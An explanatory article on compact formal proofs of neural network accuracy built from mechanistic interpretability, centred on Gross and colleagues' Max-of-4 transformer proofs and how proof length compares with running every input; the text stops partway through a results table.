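# Why a proof as large as a neural network can be cheaper than running every input

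## What is compared when a proof is set against running every input?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and after training the weights and the function are fixed. People usually measure how well the function performs by running it on a collection of examples and counting the right answers. A formal proof can also establish how well it performs. The proof starts from the weights and ends in a statement like "this network answers at least 95% of all possible inputs correctly", and anyone can check it step by step without trusting the person who wrote it.

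*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of comparing such proofs with the computation needed to run the network. Mechanistic interpretability means reverse-engineering a trained network's weights into an algorithm that a person can follow. The researchers used what they learned this way to write proofs shorter than the computation they replace. "Shorter" is ambiguous here because several different things have a length.

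### Forward pass, trace and truth table

A forward pass runs the network once on one input. It consists almost entirely of multiplying numbers by weights and adding the results. If each of the network's P weights is used about once, a forward pass takes about P operations. Jason Gross, the paper's lead author, relied on this rule of thumb in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*.

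A trace is a written record of every multiplication and addition in a computation, with each result. A truth table lists only the network's final answer on each of the N possible inputs.

In Max-of-K, a toy task from the 2024 paper, the network reads K whole numbers and has to output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on the version with four numbers, each between 0 and 63. The truth table for this version has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, entries, one for each possible input. The team chose four because it was the most numbers for which they could feasibly run every input. Gross put the time for this at a minute or a minute and a half.

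### The theorem

The statements to prove all have one form:

s̄ = E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b, with (l, t) drawn from D.

M is the network, t is an input, and l is the label, the correct answer for that input. D is the input distribution, which determines which inputs the claim covers and how much each one counts. The scoring function f compares the network's output with the label and returns a number, and E averages that number over D. So s̄ is the network's true average score, and the theorem is that s̄ is at least b.

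With accuracy as the score, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If D gives every input equal weight, as it does in the Max-of-K work, s̄ is the number of inputs the network gets right divided by N. Other scores fit the same template if they can be specified formally. For example, "outputs the largest of the four numbers" has an exact specification, but "gives helpful advice" does not yet have one.

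Two related kinds of result differ from this one. Generalization bounds in statistical learning theory concern what a known training procedure will tend to produce, while the theorem above concerns one particular network that has already been trained. Most formal verification of neural networks does deal with particular networks, but it works close to a single input. For example, in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) take one sentence, enclose the internal states that a language model reaches on reworded versions of it in a region, and compute how far an interpretable stand-in for one of the model's layers can stray from that layer anywhere inside the region. Their result is stronger than an average because it holds at every point in the region, but it applies only to that sentence and its rewordings. A bound on s̄ covers every input in D but allows the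 network to fail on some of them.

### A program and an argument

Each proof in the 2024 paper has two parts. One is a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, Q, which shows that for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true average score. Running C on the network of interest gives the number b, and the proof consists of Q and the trace of that run. Gross told Filan that he writes C in PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, and Q with pen and paper, though a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs) could be used for Q instead. The paper includes the arguments but not the traces.

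Because Q holds for any weights, a researcher can prove it once and then run C on as many networks as desired. Gross and colleagues applied the same proof strategies to 151 separately trained networks in this way. C also returns a true lower bound when the researcher has misunderstood the network, though the bound will probably be loose. This would happen if, for example, C were based on the idea that the network finds the largest number by one method, and the network in fact used another.

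Gross and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this scheme. Q is an argument about real numbers, but the trace records floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. Closing the gap requires bounds on the rounding error in C and in the network's own score, and it lowers the guarantee from b by the sum of those two bounds. They expect existing methods to handle this and left it for later work. Until someone does it, the theorems strictly apply only to an idealized network that computes without rounding.

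In principle, the length of a proof is the length of Q plus the length of the trace of C. In practice Q can be ignored, because it runs to a few pages at most and even a list of a network's weights is much longer. Proof length is therefore the length of the trace, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. To count them, Gross and colleagues ran their code on dummy arrays that have a shape but hold no numbers, and added up the operations that arrays of that shape would require. They also tracked how the count grows as the network and its inputs get larger.

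The count includes the work of checking a proof but not the work of finding it. For example, several of the programs use a singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into simple pieces ordered by importance. Computing the factors takes some effort, while confirming that given factors are valid means multiplying them out and comparing the result with the original matrix. In this case, the researchers count only the confirmation.

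The choice of formal system also matters, because in some systems a very short proof can require an enormous computation to check. Counting its symbols would then understate the work of checking it. Gross and colleagues therefore accept any system in which checking time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. For other systems, they would count the steps needed to check the proof.

The remaining quantity is tightness, the bound divided by the true score, b/s̄. A tightness of 1 means that the bound equals the true score. Calculating tightness requires knowing s̄, which the researchers could find for Max-of-4 by running every input. For longer inputs they had to estimate s̄ by sampling.

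### The baseline a proof has to beat

Two proofs are always available, whatever the network. In the empty proof, C ignores the weights and returns 0, and Q uses only the fact that accuracy cannot be negative. This takes no computation, but the bound is vacuous. In the brute-force proof, C runs the network on every input, counts the right answers and divides by N. Q is hardly longer than before, because C returns the accuracy by definition and the two sides of the inequality are equal. The bound is perfect, but the trace is the longest that would be worth writing. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later paper in the same line of work, starts from the same observation that running the network on every datapoint and recording the computation is already a proof, with an exact bound and the maximum amount of computation.

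Between them are proofs that require no insight. Suppose C contains a list of m inputs, runs the network on them, counts the correct answers and divides by N, the total number of inputs. Inputs not on the list count as wrong, so the result is a valid lower bound on accuracy for any weights. The bound cannot exceed m/N, so running the network on half of the inputs can certify a lower bound of at most 50%.

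The bound does reach m/N if the list contains only inputs that the network answers correctly. The rules above don't count the work of finding these inputs. On a plot of the bound against proof length, these proofs form a straight line that rises from the empty proof until it reaches the network's true accuracy, where the list already contains every input the network gets right. For a network that is 90% accurate, the line climbs to 90% and then stays flat.

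Running Max-of-4 on one input certifies an accuracy of only one in 16.8 million, and running it on a million inputs certifies only about 6%.

This comparison may seem unfair to running inputs, since a network that answers a million randomly chosen inputs correctly almost certainly has an accuracy far above 6%. But that conclusion is statistical and has some chance of being wrong. A proof allows no chance of error, so the accuracy it guarantees has to hold even if the network fails on every input that wasn't checked.

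The straight line also depends on the score having a minimum. Accuracy on an unexamined input can't be lower than 0. Language models are usually graded by log-loss instead, which grows without limit as the probability the model gives to the right answer shrinks. The loss on an unexamined input could therefore be arbitrarily large, so running half of the inputs sets no upper limit on the average loss without a further argument that bounds the loss on the other half.

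A proof is worth having when it lies above the line, meaning that it certifies a higher accuracy than running inputs would with the same amount of computation. Suppose C takes as much computation as m forward passes and returns a bound higher than m/N. Then it must have counted some inputs as correct without running each of them separately, and Q has to justify that for any weights. A list of outputs can't supply the justification, which has to come from the weights and, in practice, from someone's knowledge of how those weights produce the answers. Gross and colleagues found proofs well above the line for their Max-of-4 networks, including one that guarantees about 95% accuracy on average with a tiny fraction of the computation that brute force needs.

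People want such proofs partly for the guarantee, since a proof covers rare cases that testing can miss. They also want them as a measure of how well somebody understands a network, because a short proof with a tight bound is hard to find without that understanding.

Plots of the results can be misread because they put proof length on a logarithmic scale, which turns the straight line into a curve that stays near the bottom for most of the width and rises steeply at the right-hand edge. Gross briefly misjudged the plot when Filan asked him how much of the area above the baseline the Max-of-K proofs had captured, and he blamed the logarithmic axis.

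### Three sizes that are easy to confuse

| | Size | Max-of-4 network |
|---|---|---|
| Truth table | N entries | 16,777,216 |
| Weights | P numbers | 8,320 |
| Trace of running every input | about N × P operations | about 140 billion |

The figure for the weights follows from the dimensions that Gross and colleagues give, and the last figure is the product of the other two. They estimate that the brute-force proof takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion, which is a thousand times that product. A factor of about eight arises because the network applies most of its weights at each of four positions and because additions are counted separately from multiplications. The size of the network does not explain the remaining factor of more than a hundred. N × P is a good guide to how the number of operations grows, but it can't reliably predict the count for a particular piece of code.

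The weights are already a compressed form of the truth table, since 8,320 numbers determine nearly 17 million answers. A proof can still help because measuring the accuracy by running the network means using the weights to compute all N answers, which takes the N × P computation in the bottom row.

A short description of the truth table does not help either. If a Max-of-4 network never errs, "It outputs the largest number" describes its truth table completely in five words. Gross used this example with Filan to explain why he does not grade explanations by how briefly they describe a network's behavior. The description would fit every flawless Max-of-4 network, and it gives no reason to believe that these particular 8,320 weights belong to one.

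A compact proof compresses the trace, and the trace can shrink without the network getting smaller. One approach that Gross and others have pursued uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses the activity in many layers of the original as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary typically has many more features than a layer of the original has dimensions, so it makes the description of the network longer. However, only a few features are active on any given input, and if a proof can exploit that, the work per input falls. A proof's length should therefore be compared with the number in the bottom row of the table, and by that comparison a proof many times longer than the list of weights can still be very short.

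## How can a proof as long as the weights be a saving?

Running a network with P weights on N inputs uses every weight again for each input, so the trace has about N × P operations. A proof can be shorter if it goes through the weights once and reaches a conclusion that holds for all the inputs.

A network much simpler than any in real use shows how this can work. It has 100 switches, each on or off, and one weight for each switch. The network starts from a fixed number, adds the weights of the switches that are on, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. The switches have 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰, so nobody could run the network on all of them.

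Suppose someone claims that this network answers "yes" on every setting. The total is lowest when the switches with negative weights are on and the others are off, so a checker can add all the negative weights to the starting number and see whether the result is above zero. This takes at most 100 additions. If the lowest total is above zero, so is every other total, and the claim is true. If it isn't, the claim fails on that setting.

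The shortcut works because each switch in this network adds the same amount whatever the other switches are doing, so the checker can find the worst case one weight at a time. In a transformer, the contributions affect each other. A proof has to account for that, which makes it longer and usually loosens the bound.

### N × P against N + P

In the switch example, a formula ("all settings of 100 switches") describes the inputs, so the checker never has to read them. Often the inputs come as a list instead, such as a file of questions with their answers. The checker then has to read every item, because any item it skips has to count as a wrong answer. Reading the list takes about N operations and reading the weights takes about P, so the shortest proof one can reasonably hope for takes about N + P operations to check.

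Gross told Filan that a good explanation of a network should aim to take only one pass over the weights and one over the dataset. Filan remarked that doing better would require knowing in advance that some part could be skipped. Gross said most interpretability work isn't close to this target, though he thought a proof about modular addition had roughly reached it for one part of a network.

For N inputs and P weights, the saving is N × P divided by N + P. When one number is much larger than the other, the sum is close to the larger number, so the saving is close to the smaller one. For example, with a million weights and a thousand inputs, the ideal proof is about 999 times shorter than the brute-force proof. When a formula describes the inputs, the N in the sum can disappear, and the saving can be as large as N.

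Existing proofs take more than one pass through the weights. If a proof takes as many operations as c passes and doesn't have to read a list of inputs, it is N/c times shorter than brute force over N inputs. It saves nothing if c is as large as N.

### Where the saving is large, modest or nil

The table applies this to five claims. The last column assumes a proof that takes as many operations as 250 passes through the weights, about the length of one of the shorter proofs for Max-of-4.

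| Inputs the claim covers | N | P | Saving with 1 pass | Saving with 250 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs to Max-of-4 | 16.8 million | 8,320 | 16.8 million times | 67,000 times |
| All sums modulo 113 | 12,769 | more than N | 12,769 times | 51 times |
| All texts of 1,000 tokens | about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | 100 billion | about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ times | about 10⁴⁶⁹⁷ times |
| A language model's training text | 2 trillion | 100 billion | 95 billion times | 7 billion times |
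| 200 test questions | 200 | 100 billion | 200 times | none |

Of the Max-of-4 network's 8,320 weights, 2,048 turn each of the 64 possible numbers into an internal list of 32 values, 128 mark the four positions, 4,096 are in the attention layer (which decides which of the four numbers to read from), and 2,048 turn the result into a score for each possible answer. There are about 2,000 times as many inputs as weights. If the checker were given the inputs as a list, it would spend nearly all its time reading the list, even with the ideal proof.

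Gross and colleagues estimate that their proof of about 95% accuracy takes 2²⁵ operations (34 million) and their proof of about 70% takes 2²¹ (2.1 million). The N × P figure of 140 billion is about 4,000 times the first and 67,000 times the second. The 70% proof takes fewer operations than there are inputs, so it can't use even one operation per input.

Longer inputs widen the gap quickly. With 20 numbers instead of four, there are 64¹⁶, or about 10²⁹, times as many inputs. Running all of them at the speed Gross reported for Max-of-4 would take about 10²⁹ minutes, and the universe is less than 10¹⁶ minutes old. Gross told Filan that this would cost roughly as much as training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, but that estimate is much too low. The network would need only 512 more weights, to mark the 16 extra positions. The computation needed for the 95% proof grows with the cube of the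 number of possible values and the square of the input length, so it would increase about 25-fold.

**Modular addition.** The network reads two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are 113², or 12,769, possible inputs. The network needs one table that turns each of the 113 numbers into an internal list of values and another that turns the final list into 113 scores. If the internal lists have 57 or more values, these two tables alone contain more weights than the task has inputs. With 128 values, they contain 28,928 weights.

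For modular addition, a proof could still be several thousand times shorter than brute force, but brute force already takes little compute. Even if the network had a million weights, running every input would take about 13 billion operations, less than a tenth of the figure for Max-of-4. A proof equivalent to 4,000 passes, like the longer of the two Max-of-4 proofs above, would be only about three times shorter than brute force. Researchers who prove things about modular addition already know the network's accuracy from running it, and they use the proofs to test how well they understand it.

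A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 1,000 of them has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, more than any computer will ever run. A proof equivalent to a billion passes through 100 billion weights would take 10²⁰ operations, far less than training a model of that size takes. But nobody has such a proof, and Gross doesn't expect one for models as companies currently train them.

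Most of those 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts are gibberish, so people may care more about a list of real text, such as the model's training data. In the discussion thread *The combined object ‘(network, dataset)’ is much larger than the network itself*, commenters disagreed about how much adding the data enlarges the problem. One argued that the network and its data together are larger than the network by only a constant factor, perhaps 20, because developers following the usual recipe train on about 20 tokens per weight. Another replied that the two sizes multiply, since each piece of data interacts with the weights to produce its own activations (the intermediate results inside the network).

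Both are right, but they describe different things. Storing the weights and the data takes about 21 numbers per weight. Recording the computation means recording 20 × P² operations, where P is the number of weights, which comes to 2 × 10²³ for 100 billion weights. That is about 95 billion times the amount stored, as the table shows, and a proof would have to recover some of that factor.

The last row of the table shows a case where a proof saves no computation. The claim covers only 200 test questions, so running them all takes 200 passes, while the proof takes the equivalent of 250.

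### Why the weights have to be read

The description "it outputs the largest number" is true of every Max-of-4 network that makes no mistakes, so it can't replace a pass through the weights. If someone changes one weight so that the network fails on some inputs, the description becomes false, and a checker can discover this only by examining the weights or running the inputs.

A certificate that leaves out a weight has to be valid for every value that weight could take, including the worst one. If the weight matters, such a certificate can usually guarantee only a weak result. The P in N + P comes from including the weights to avoid this.

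In his interview with Filan, Gross compared explaining a network to explaining how a person grows. Describing the growth processes would not be enough, because some poisons kill in tiny doses, so a full explanation would also have to show that no molecule in the body acts like one of them. Similarly, a full explanation of Max-of-4 must show that nothing in the weights pushes a wrong answer above the right one, which doesn't follow from knowing how the network usually finds the largest number.

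### The length of the blueprint and the length of the film

Gross discussed which length matters with Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of brief notes on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq was responding to people who hope to make networks safe by describing every part of them. These people often discuss the trade-off between an explanation's completeness and precision and its length, which he thought was premature. He said he doesn't understand how GPT-4 can talk, in the way that a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar needs a basic understanding of combustion engines, and neither a description of every plate and cable nor a debate about the blueprint's length would help much. Bushnaq wanted the equivalent for language models, a sketch of a program that could talk and that he could write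 himself without training anything.

In a forum comment collected in *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*, Gross answered that the length of the weights is the wrong baseline. An explanation that uses no insight is as long as "the program trace of running the network on every datapoint" in the training data, which is much longer than the list of weights. In terms of the car, the weights are the blueprint and the trace is a film of every part moving on every journey. Gross argued that understanding comes from compressing the film. If the scholar knew how a spark forms and that gasoline ignites and expands, a frame-by-frame account of the car would eventually convince him that it can move, and he would then only have to fit the account into his head. For neural networks, Gross said, we already have the corresponding building blocks, the floating-point operations.

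Gross is right about the length. A blueprint shorter than the original doesn't reduce the work of confirming how the car behaves, and a proof has to confirm behavior. His evidence that compression goes together with understanding is the Max-of-K work, in which he and his colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs tended to rely on more knowledge of how the network works.

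But this doesn't fully answer Bushnaq. He complained that he has no idea how a program could talk at all, and changing the definition of length doesn't explain how. Gross treats fitting the account into the scholar's head as the remaining step, but that step is most of what Bushnaq was asking for. The Max-of-K results don't help much here either. The researchers worked out the network's method with standard interpretability techniques before they wrote the proofs, and they acknowledge that the proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights.

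Gross drew a related distinction when he spoke to Filan, between how it is possible to do a task and how one particular set of weights comes to do it that way. Once a proof is down to about N + P, nearly all of its length goes to answering the second question. There could still be more to learn about the first, but learning it would hardly change the length, so proof length is a poor measure of what Bushnaq wants.

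Another commenter in the thread doubted that language models have "key internal gears" that a short program could capture. If the commenter is right, there may be no short proof about these models either.

Gross and Bushnaq are closer in their choice of tools than this exchange suggests. Filan (2025), in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, names Bushnaq as a joint first author of a method that breaks a network's weights into parts while minimizing the description length of its mechanisms. Gross considers that method and crosscoders the interpretability work that comes closest to N + P.

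### Why a larger network can have a shorter trace

A trace can shrink even when the network grows. Suppose a layer multiplies a list of 1,000 values by a 1,000 × 1,000 table of weights, which takes a million multiplications per input. A researcher then rewrites the layer with a dictionary of 20,000 features, each of which has 1,000 numbers of its own. The rewritten layer contains 20 million numbers, 20 times as many as before. But if only 50 features are active on any one input, the work per input is 50 × 1,000, or 50,000 multiplications, one-twentieth as many as before. Over a million inputs, the original layer needs 10¹² multiplications and the rewritten one needs 5 × 10¹⁰. Reading the larger dictionary once adds only 20 million operations.

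Some networks already have this property. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, is a "mixture of experts", meaning that it sends each input through only some of its weights. Gross told Filan that although the model has 600 to 700 billion weights, its brute-force trace should be about as long as that of a model with 40 billion. This saving requires no proof, because the unused weights don't take part in the computation.

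A sparse rewriting of an ordinary network requires a proof because it only approximates the original. The proof can list the active features for each input, so the checker doesn't have to find them, but the checker still has to confirm that the rewritten network gives nearly the same results as the original. Checking this separately for every input would mean running the original network on every input, which would eliminate the saving.

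Gross's plan for crosscoders was to check pairs of features instead of inputs. With F features, this takes about F² forward passes, plus a smaller amount of work for each data point. It can only use less computation than running every input if F² is smaller than N, the number of data points. With the example's 20,000 features, F² is 400 million, so the dataset would need more than 400 million data points. Gross conceded that the method might not save any computation.

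He also expected the bounds to be vacuous unless the number of features came close to the number of data points. With that many features, F² would be far larger than N, and the proof would be longer than brute force. The project therefore used the pairwise checks to measure how strongly features interact, and didn't aim to complete a proof.

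## How is a small transformer proved accurate without running every input?

The crosscoder project did not complete a proof, but Gross and colleagues completed one for Max-of-4. They trained each of their 151 networks on 384,000 random sequences, about 2.3% of the possible inputs. On average, a network answers 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs correctly and about 13,000 incorrectly. Gross and colleagues published the work at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference.

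### Three paths from input to answer

These networks have one attention layer and no MLP layer (the part that applies a nonlinear function neuron by neuron). At each of the four positions, the network looks up a list of 32 values for the number there and adds 32 values for the position. At the last position, the attention layer gives each of the four positions a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of what the positions contribute. The network adds the last position's own list to this average, converts the total into 64 scores, one per possible answer, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

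Apart from the conversion of attention scores into weights, all of this is multiplication and addition. A checker can therefore multiply the weight matrices together in advance, and the network's output splits into three paths. The QK path (for "query" and "key") determines how much weight each position gets, and it is a table with one entry for every pair of last number and attended number. The OV path ("output" and "value") determines what a position contributes once it has weight, and its table pairs the attended number with each possible answer. The direct path goes around the attention layer, and its table pairs the last number with each possible answer. Written out, the score of an answer w is

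score(w) = Σᵢ αᵢ · (OV[tᵢ, w] + OVpos[i, w]) + Direct[q, w]

where t₁ to t₄ are the input numbers, q is the last of them, and αᵢ is the weight on position i. The weights come from a function called softmax:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₄)), with sᵢ = QK[q, tᵢ] + QKpos[q, i]

QKpos and OVpos are small tables for the effect of position, with 256 entries each. The three main tables have 64 × 64 entries each, which brings the total to 12,800. That is more than the network's 8,320 weights, but the checker computes the tables once and reuses them for every input.

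Gross and colleagues examined the tables of one network and then confirmed the same pattern in all 151. In the QK table, the score hardly depends on the last number, and it rises by about 1.24 whenever the attended number goes up by one. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. In the OV table, the entry for the attended number is on average about 22 points higher than the other entries in its row, and for numbers from about 7 upwards it is the highest. The direct path and the position tables have little effect. When the team set QKpos to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

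The network puts most of its attention weight on the largest number and copies that number to the output. For the input 49, 20, 50, 30, the number 50 gets about 77% of the weight and 49 gets about 23%, while 20 and 30 get almost nothing. If both rows of the OV table have the average margin of 22 points, 50 scores about 12 points higher than 49, which is too large a gap for the direct path to reverse.

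This account describes typical entries in the tables, and a proof also has to cover the untypical ones.

### Why the weights are the difficult part

Let m be the largest number in the input. The network is right if score(w) − score(m) is negative for every wrong answer w. The checker can't find the worst input by choosing each number separately, as it could with the 100 switches, because changing one number changes the attention weights on all four positions.

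A weighted average can't exceed its largest item, which gives an easy bound without knowing the weights. But this bound allows all of the weight to fall on a wrong number, and then any input might produce a wrong answer. Gross and colleagues note that the resulting lower bound on accuracy is 0%. The proof needs a worst case close to the worst the network can actually do.

### Replacing mixed sequences with pure ones

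Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on the inputs 50, 20, 20, 40 and 50, 30, 30, 40, it is also right on 50, 20, 30, 40. The largest number and the last number are the same in all three inputs, and only the middle two vary. Their proof is a fairly long calculation, but there is a short reason the result holds.

Fix a wrong answer w. The pull of a number t in position i is the product of a factor pᵢ that depends on the position and a factor eₜ that depends on the number. Let vₜ be OV[t, w] − OV[t, m], the amount by which attending to t favors the wrong answer. The OV path's contribution to score(w) − score(m) is then the fraction

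(A + p₂·e₂₀·v₂₀ + p₃·e₃₀·v₃₀) / (B + p₂·e₂₀ + p₃·e₃₀)

where A and B come from the 50 and the 40. For the sequence with two 20s, the numerator is A + (p₂ + p₃)·e₂₀·v₂₀ and the denominator is B + (p₂ + p₃)·e₂₀. The sequence with two 30s has the same form. Now average the two numerators, giving the first a share of p₂/(p₂ + p₃) and the second the remaining share. The result is exactly the numerator of the mixed sequence, and the same average of the denominators gives its denominator. A fraction built this way always lies between the two fractions it came from, as (1 + 3)/(2 + 4) lies between 1/2 and 3/4. If both original fractions are low enough for the right answer to win, so is the mixed one.

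The same averaging works with three varying positions, or with nineteen. So the checker only needs to look at what Gross and colleagues call pure sequences, which contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other.

The order of the numbers still matters a little, because each position has its own factor pᵢ. Suppose c of the first three positions hold a smaller number x and the others hold m. Let X be the sum of the position factors under the x's. The fraction above is one straight-line function of X divided by another, so it only rises or only falls as X grows. Its worst value therefore occurs when the x's occupy the positions with the largest factors or those with the smallest, and the checker tries only those two arrangements. This saves little with four positions, where there are at most three arrangements, but with 20 positions there can be more than 90,000.

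Two more simplifications reduce the computation in each check but loosen the bound. The checker replaces the weighted average of the OVpos entries with the largest of them, which loosens the bound only slightly because the entries are small. It also picks the worst wrong answer separately for each part of the sum, so it doesn't have to go through all 64 answers for every pure sequence. The worst wrong answer might be 12 for the direct path and 37 for an attended number, and the checker adds the two worst-case amounts although no single answer receives both.

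### Counting the inputs that the checks cover

For each choice of largest number m, last number q and count c, the checker tests every smaller number x and records which ones pass. The model is guaranteed to be correct on any input whose smaller numbers all passed, so the checker can count these inputs without running them.

For example, suppose m is 50, q is 40 and c is 2. The 50 can be in any of the first three positions, and the other two hold numbers from 0 to 49, which makes 3 × 50², or 7,500 inputs. The checker makes 50 checks. If 47 numbers pass, it counts 3 × 47², or 6,627 inputs as correct. It counts the remaining 873 as wrong, including many that pair a passing number with a failing one, which the network may well get right.

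The proof needs fewer than 64³ × 4 checks, or about a million. It is called a "cubic proof" because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values. Neither the last number nor x can be larger than m, so the exact number of checks is 178,816, which is 94 times fewer than the number of inputs.

The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.31% on average over the 151 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points, and takes about 2²⁵ operations. It uses little of the explanation of how the network finds the largest number, only the split into three paths, the behavior of softmax, and the observation that position matters little. The observation about position affects only how tight the bound is. The proof doesn't require larger numbers to get more weight.

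### How much of the saving comes from grouping

The saving depends on how many operations brute force takes, and the published figures differ. The paper gives 2⁴⁷, over a hundred times more than the network's size explains. The team's first figures, released in June 2024, were 2⁴⁰ operations in total, or about 65,000 per forward pass. That fits the network's size, so 2⁴⁰ is probably closer to the truth. By that figure, the cubic proof is about 33,000 times shorter than brute force.

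The accuracy bounds changed too. In June 2024 they were 98.45% for the cubic proof and 83.2% for the sub-cubic proof, the best-known shorter one. The paper now has 95.31% and 70.2%, and these later, lower figures are safer to use.

Covering many inputs with one check accounts for only part of the factor of 33,000. If a checker multiplied out the five tables first and then ran every input from them, each input would take roughly 600 operations, nearly all of them to add up scores for the 64 answers. The total would be about 10 billion operations, already about 110 times fewer than in the ordinary brute-force trace. This saving requires only the algebra that splits the output into paths, with no insight into the particular network. Grouping the inputs gives the factor of 94, and choosing the worst answer separately for each term gives most of the remaining factor of about three.

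Of these, only the grouping improves rapidly with longer inputs, because each extra position multiplies the number of inputs by 64 while the number of checks grows slowly.

### Getting below the cube

The cubic proof goes through all triples of numbers in two places. It tests every x for every pair of m and q, and it combines tables that share only one of their two numbers. To make the proof even shorter, the checker has to avoid going through all the triples, and for this the researchers had to use what they knew about the network.

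Another proof replaces the cubic proof's individual tests of x with a gap. Since weight falls by a factor of more than three with each step down, a number well below the maximum hardly affects the output, and its exact value doesn't need to be checked. For each m, q and c, the proof gives a gap g, and one check covers all inputs in which every number other than m is at most m − g. With m at 50, q at 40, c at 2 and a gap of 3, one check covers 3 × 48², or 6,912, inputs, for which the cubic proof would make 48 checks.

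The check has to hold for the worst numbers in the allowed range. The checker finds the number that takes the most attention weight from m and the number whose OV row does the most harm, and treats them as the same number. Finding the highest attention score among the numbers up to each limit takes little compute, because the checker can keep a running maximum as the limit rises.

Typical values from the network the team studied most closely show why a gap of a few steps is enough. Attending to the maximum favors the right answer by at least 7 points in about 96% of cases. Attending to a smaller number can favor some wrong answer by around 43 points, but this effect is scaled by the attention weight on that number. The scaled effect is about 13 points when the number is one step below the maximum, which is still more than 7, but only about 1 point at three steps below and 0.3 at four.

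The team's simple search for the gaps takes longer than running every input, but only the finished list and its checks count toward proof length. Most gaps are between 1 and 5. Inputs with a number inside the gap are counted as wrong in the proof. These make up about 6.9% of all inputs for the same closely studied network. Using gaps reduces the number of checks to 6,301, or about one for every 2,700 inputs.

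### Separate worst cases and the "mean+diff" trick

The other triples arise when the checker adds up tables. The direct path depends on the last number and the answer, and the OV path's main term depends on the largest number and the answer, so adding them for every combination takes 64³ additions. The checker can instead find the worst last number for each answer, which takes 64² steps, and then add that worst value to the OV entries, which takes another 64². The drawback is that the checker may use a last number that can't occur in the case it is checking.

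Separate worst cases can be very loose when both tables vary a lot with the number that they share. Suppose a checker needs a lower limit on f(x, y) + g(y, z), with the following values:

| | f, for the two values of x | g, for the two values of z |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 10 and 11 | −8 and −7 |
| y = 2 | 0 and 2 | 3 and 4 |

The true minimum of f + g is 2, at y = 1, where f is 10 and g is −8. Taking the worst case of each function separately gives 0 − 8 = −8, which is too low because f is lowest at y = 2 and g is lowest at y = 1.

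Gross and colleagues fix most of this with the "mean+diff" trick. The checker averages f over x, which gives 10.5 at y = 1 and 1 at y = 2, and adds these averages to g. The lowest value of the sum is 2.5. Subtracting the averages from f leaves a remainder that is at worst −1. The limit is therefore 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, close to the true value of 2, and computing it never requires checking x, y and z together. The trick helps when f varies much more with y than with x. If f also varies a lot with x, the result can be worse than the simple limit, though it is still valid.

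The Max-of-4 networks meet the condition because neither the attention scores nor the direct path varies much with the last number. The sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2% accuracy with the trick and 34.9% without it, using about the same amount of computation.

### Shrinking the QK table

The sub-cubic proof still computes the QK, OV and direct tables in full. Multiplying a 64 × 32 matrix by a 32 × 64 matrix takes 64 × 32 × 64, or 131,072, multiplications, about 16 times the number of weights in the network. A proof can avoid these matrix products only if each table has a short description, and the QK table has one.

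Singular value decomposition writes the QK table as a sum of pieces, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The first piece has a size of about 7,800 and the second about 13. The column in the first piece is almost constant, and the row rises steadily with the attended number. So the table's 4,096 entries are very nearly one list of 64 scores, repeated in every row, that measures how large each number is. The researchers call this the size direction, and this is where the proof first contains something like "the network pays more attention to larger numbers".

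The checker also has to bound how much the remaining pieces can change the attention scores. It has to do this without multiplying out the full table, because that would cancel the saving in computation.

### The "max row-diff" trick

Only differences within a row of such a product matter, because adding the same number to every answer's score, or to every position's attention score, doesn't change the model's answer. So the method only needs to bound the largest difference between two entries in the same row.

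Let aₖ be the entries of one row of the first matrix, and let Bₖ be the rows of the second. The difference between entries i and j in the corresponding row of the product is the sum over k of aₖ · (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ). This is at most the sum over k of |aₖ| times the spread of row Bₖ (its largest entry minus its smallest). The checker finds the 32 spreads by reading the second matrix's 2,048 entries once, then combines them with each of the 64 rows of the first matrix, using 2,048 multiplications. This takes about 4,096 operations in total, compared with 131,072 multiplications for the full product.

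The trick ignores cancellation, so its limit can be too high. If the row is (1, −1) and the second matrix has rows (5, 3) and (4, 2), the product is (1, 1), whose entries are equal, but the trick gives a limit of 2 + 2 = 4 on their difference. To get a tighter limit, the checker can first subtract the average row from each row of the first matrix, compute the average row's effect exactly, and apply the trick only to the differences that remain.

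The team applied these ideas to the direct path and to what was left over from the QK table. They combined ten ways of treating the QK leftovers with five ways of treating the direct path, and used each combination with and without mean+diff, which gave 100 sub-cubic strategies. The cubic and brute-force proofs bring the total to 102. The table below shows the main results. The check counts follow from the team's algorithms, and the other columns are the published estimates, with accuracy averaged over the 151 networks.

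| Proof | Checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 16,777,216 | 2⁴⁷ (2⁴⁰ in the first release) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 178,816 | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
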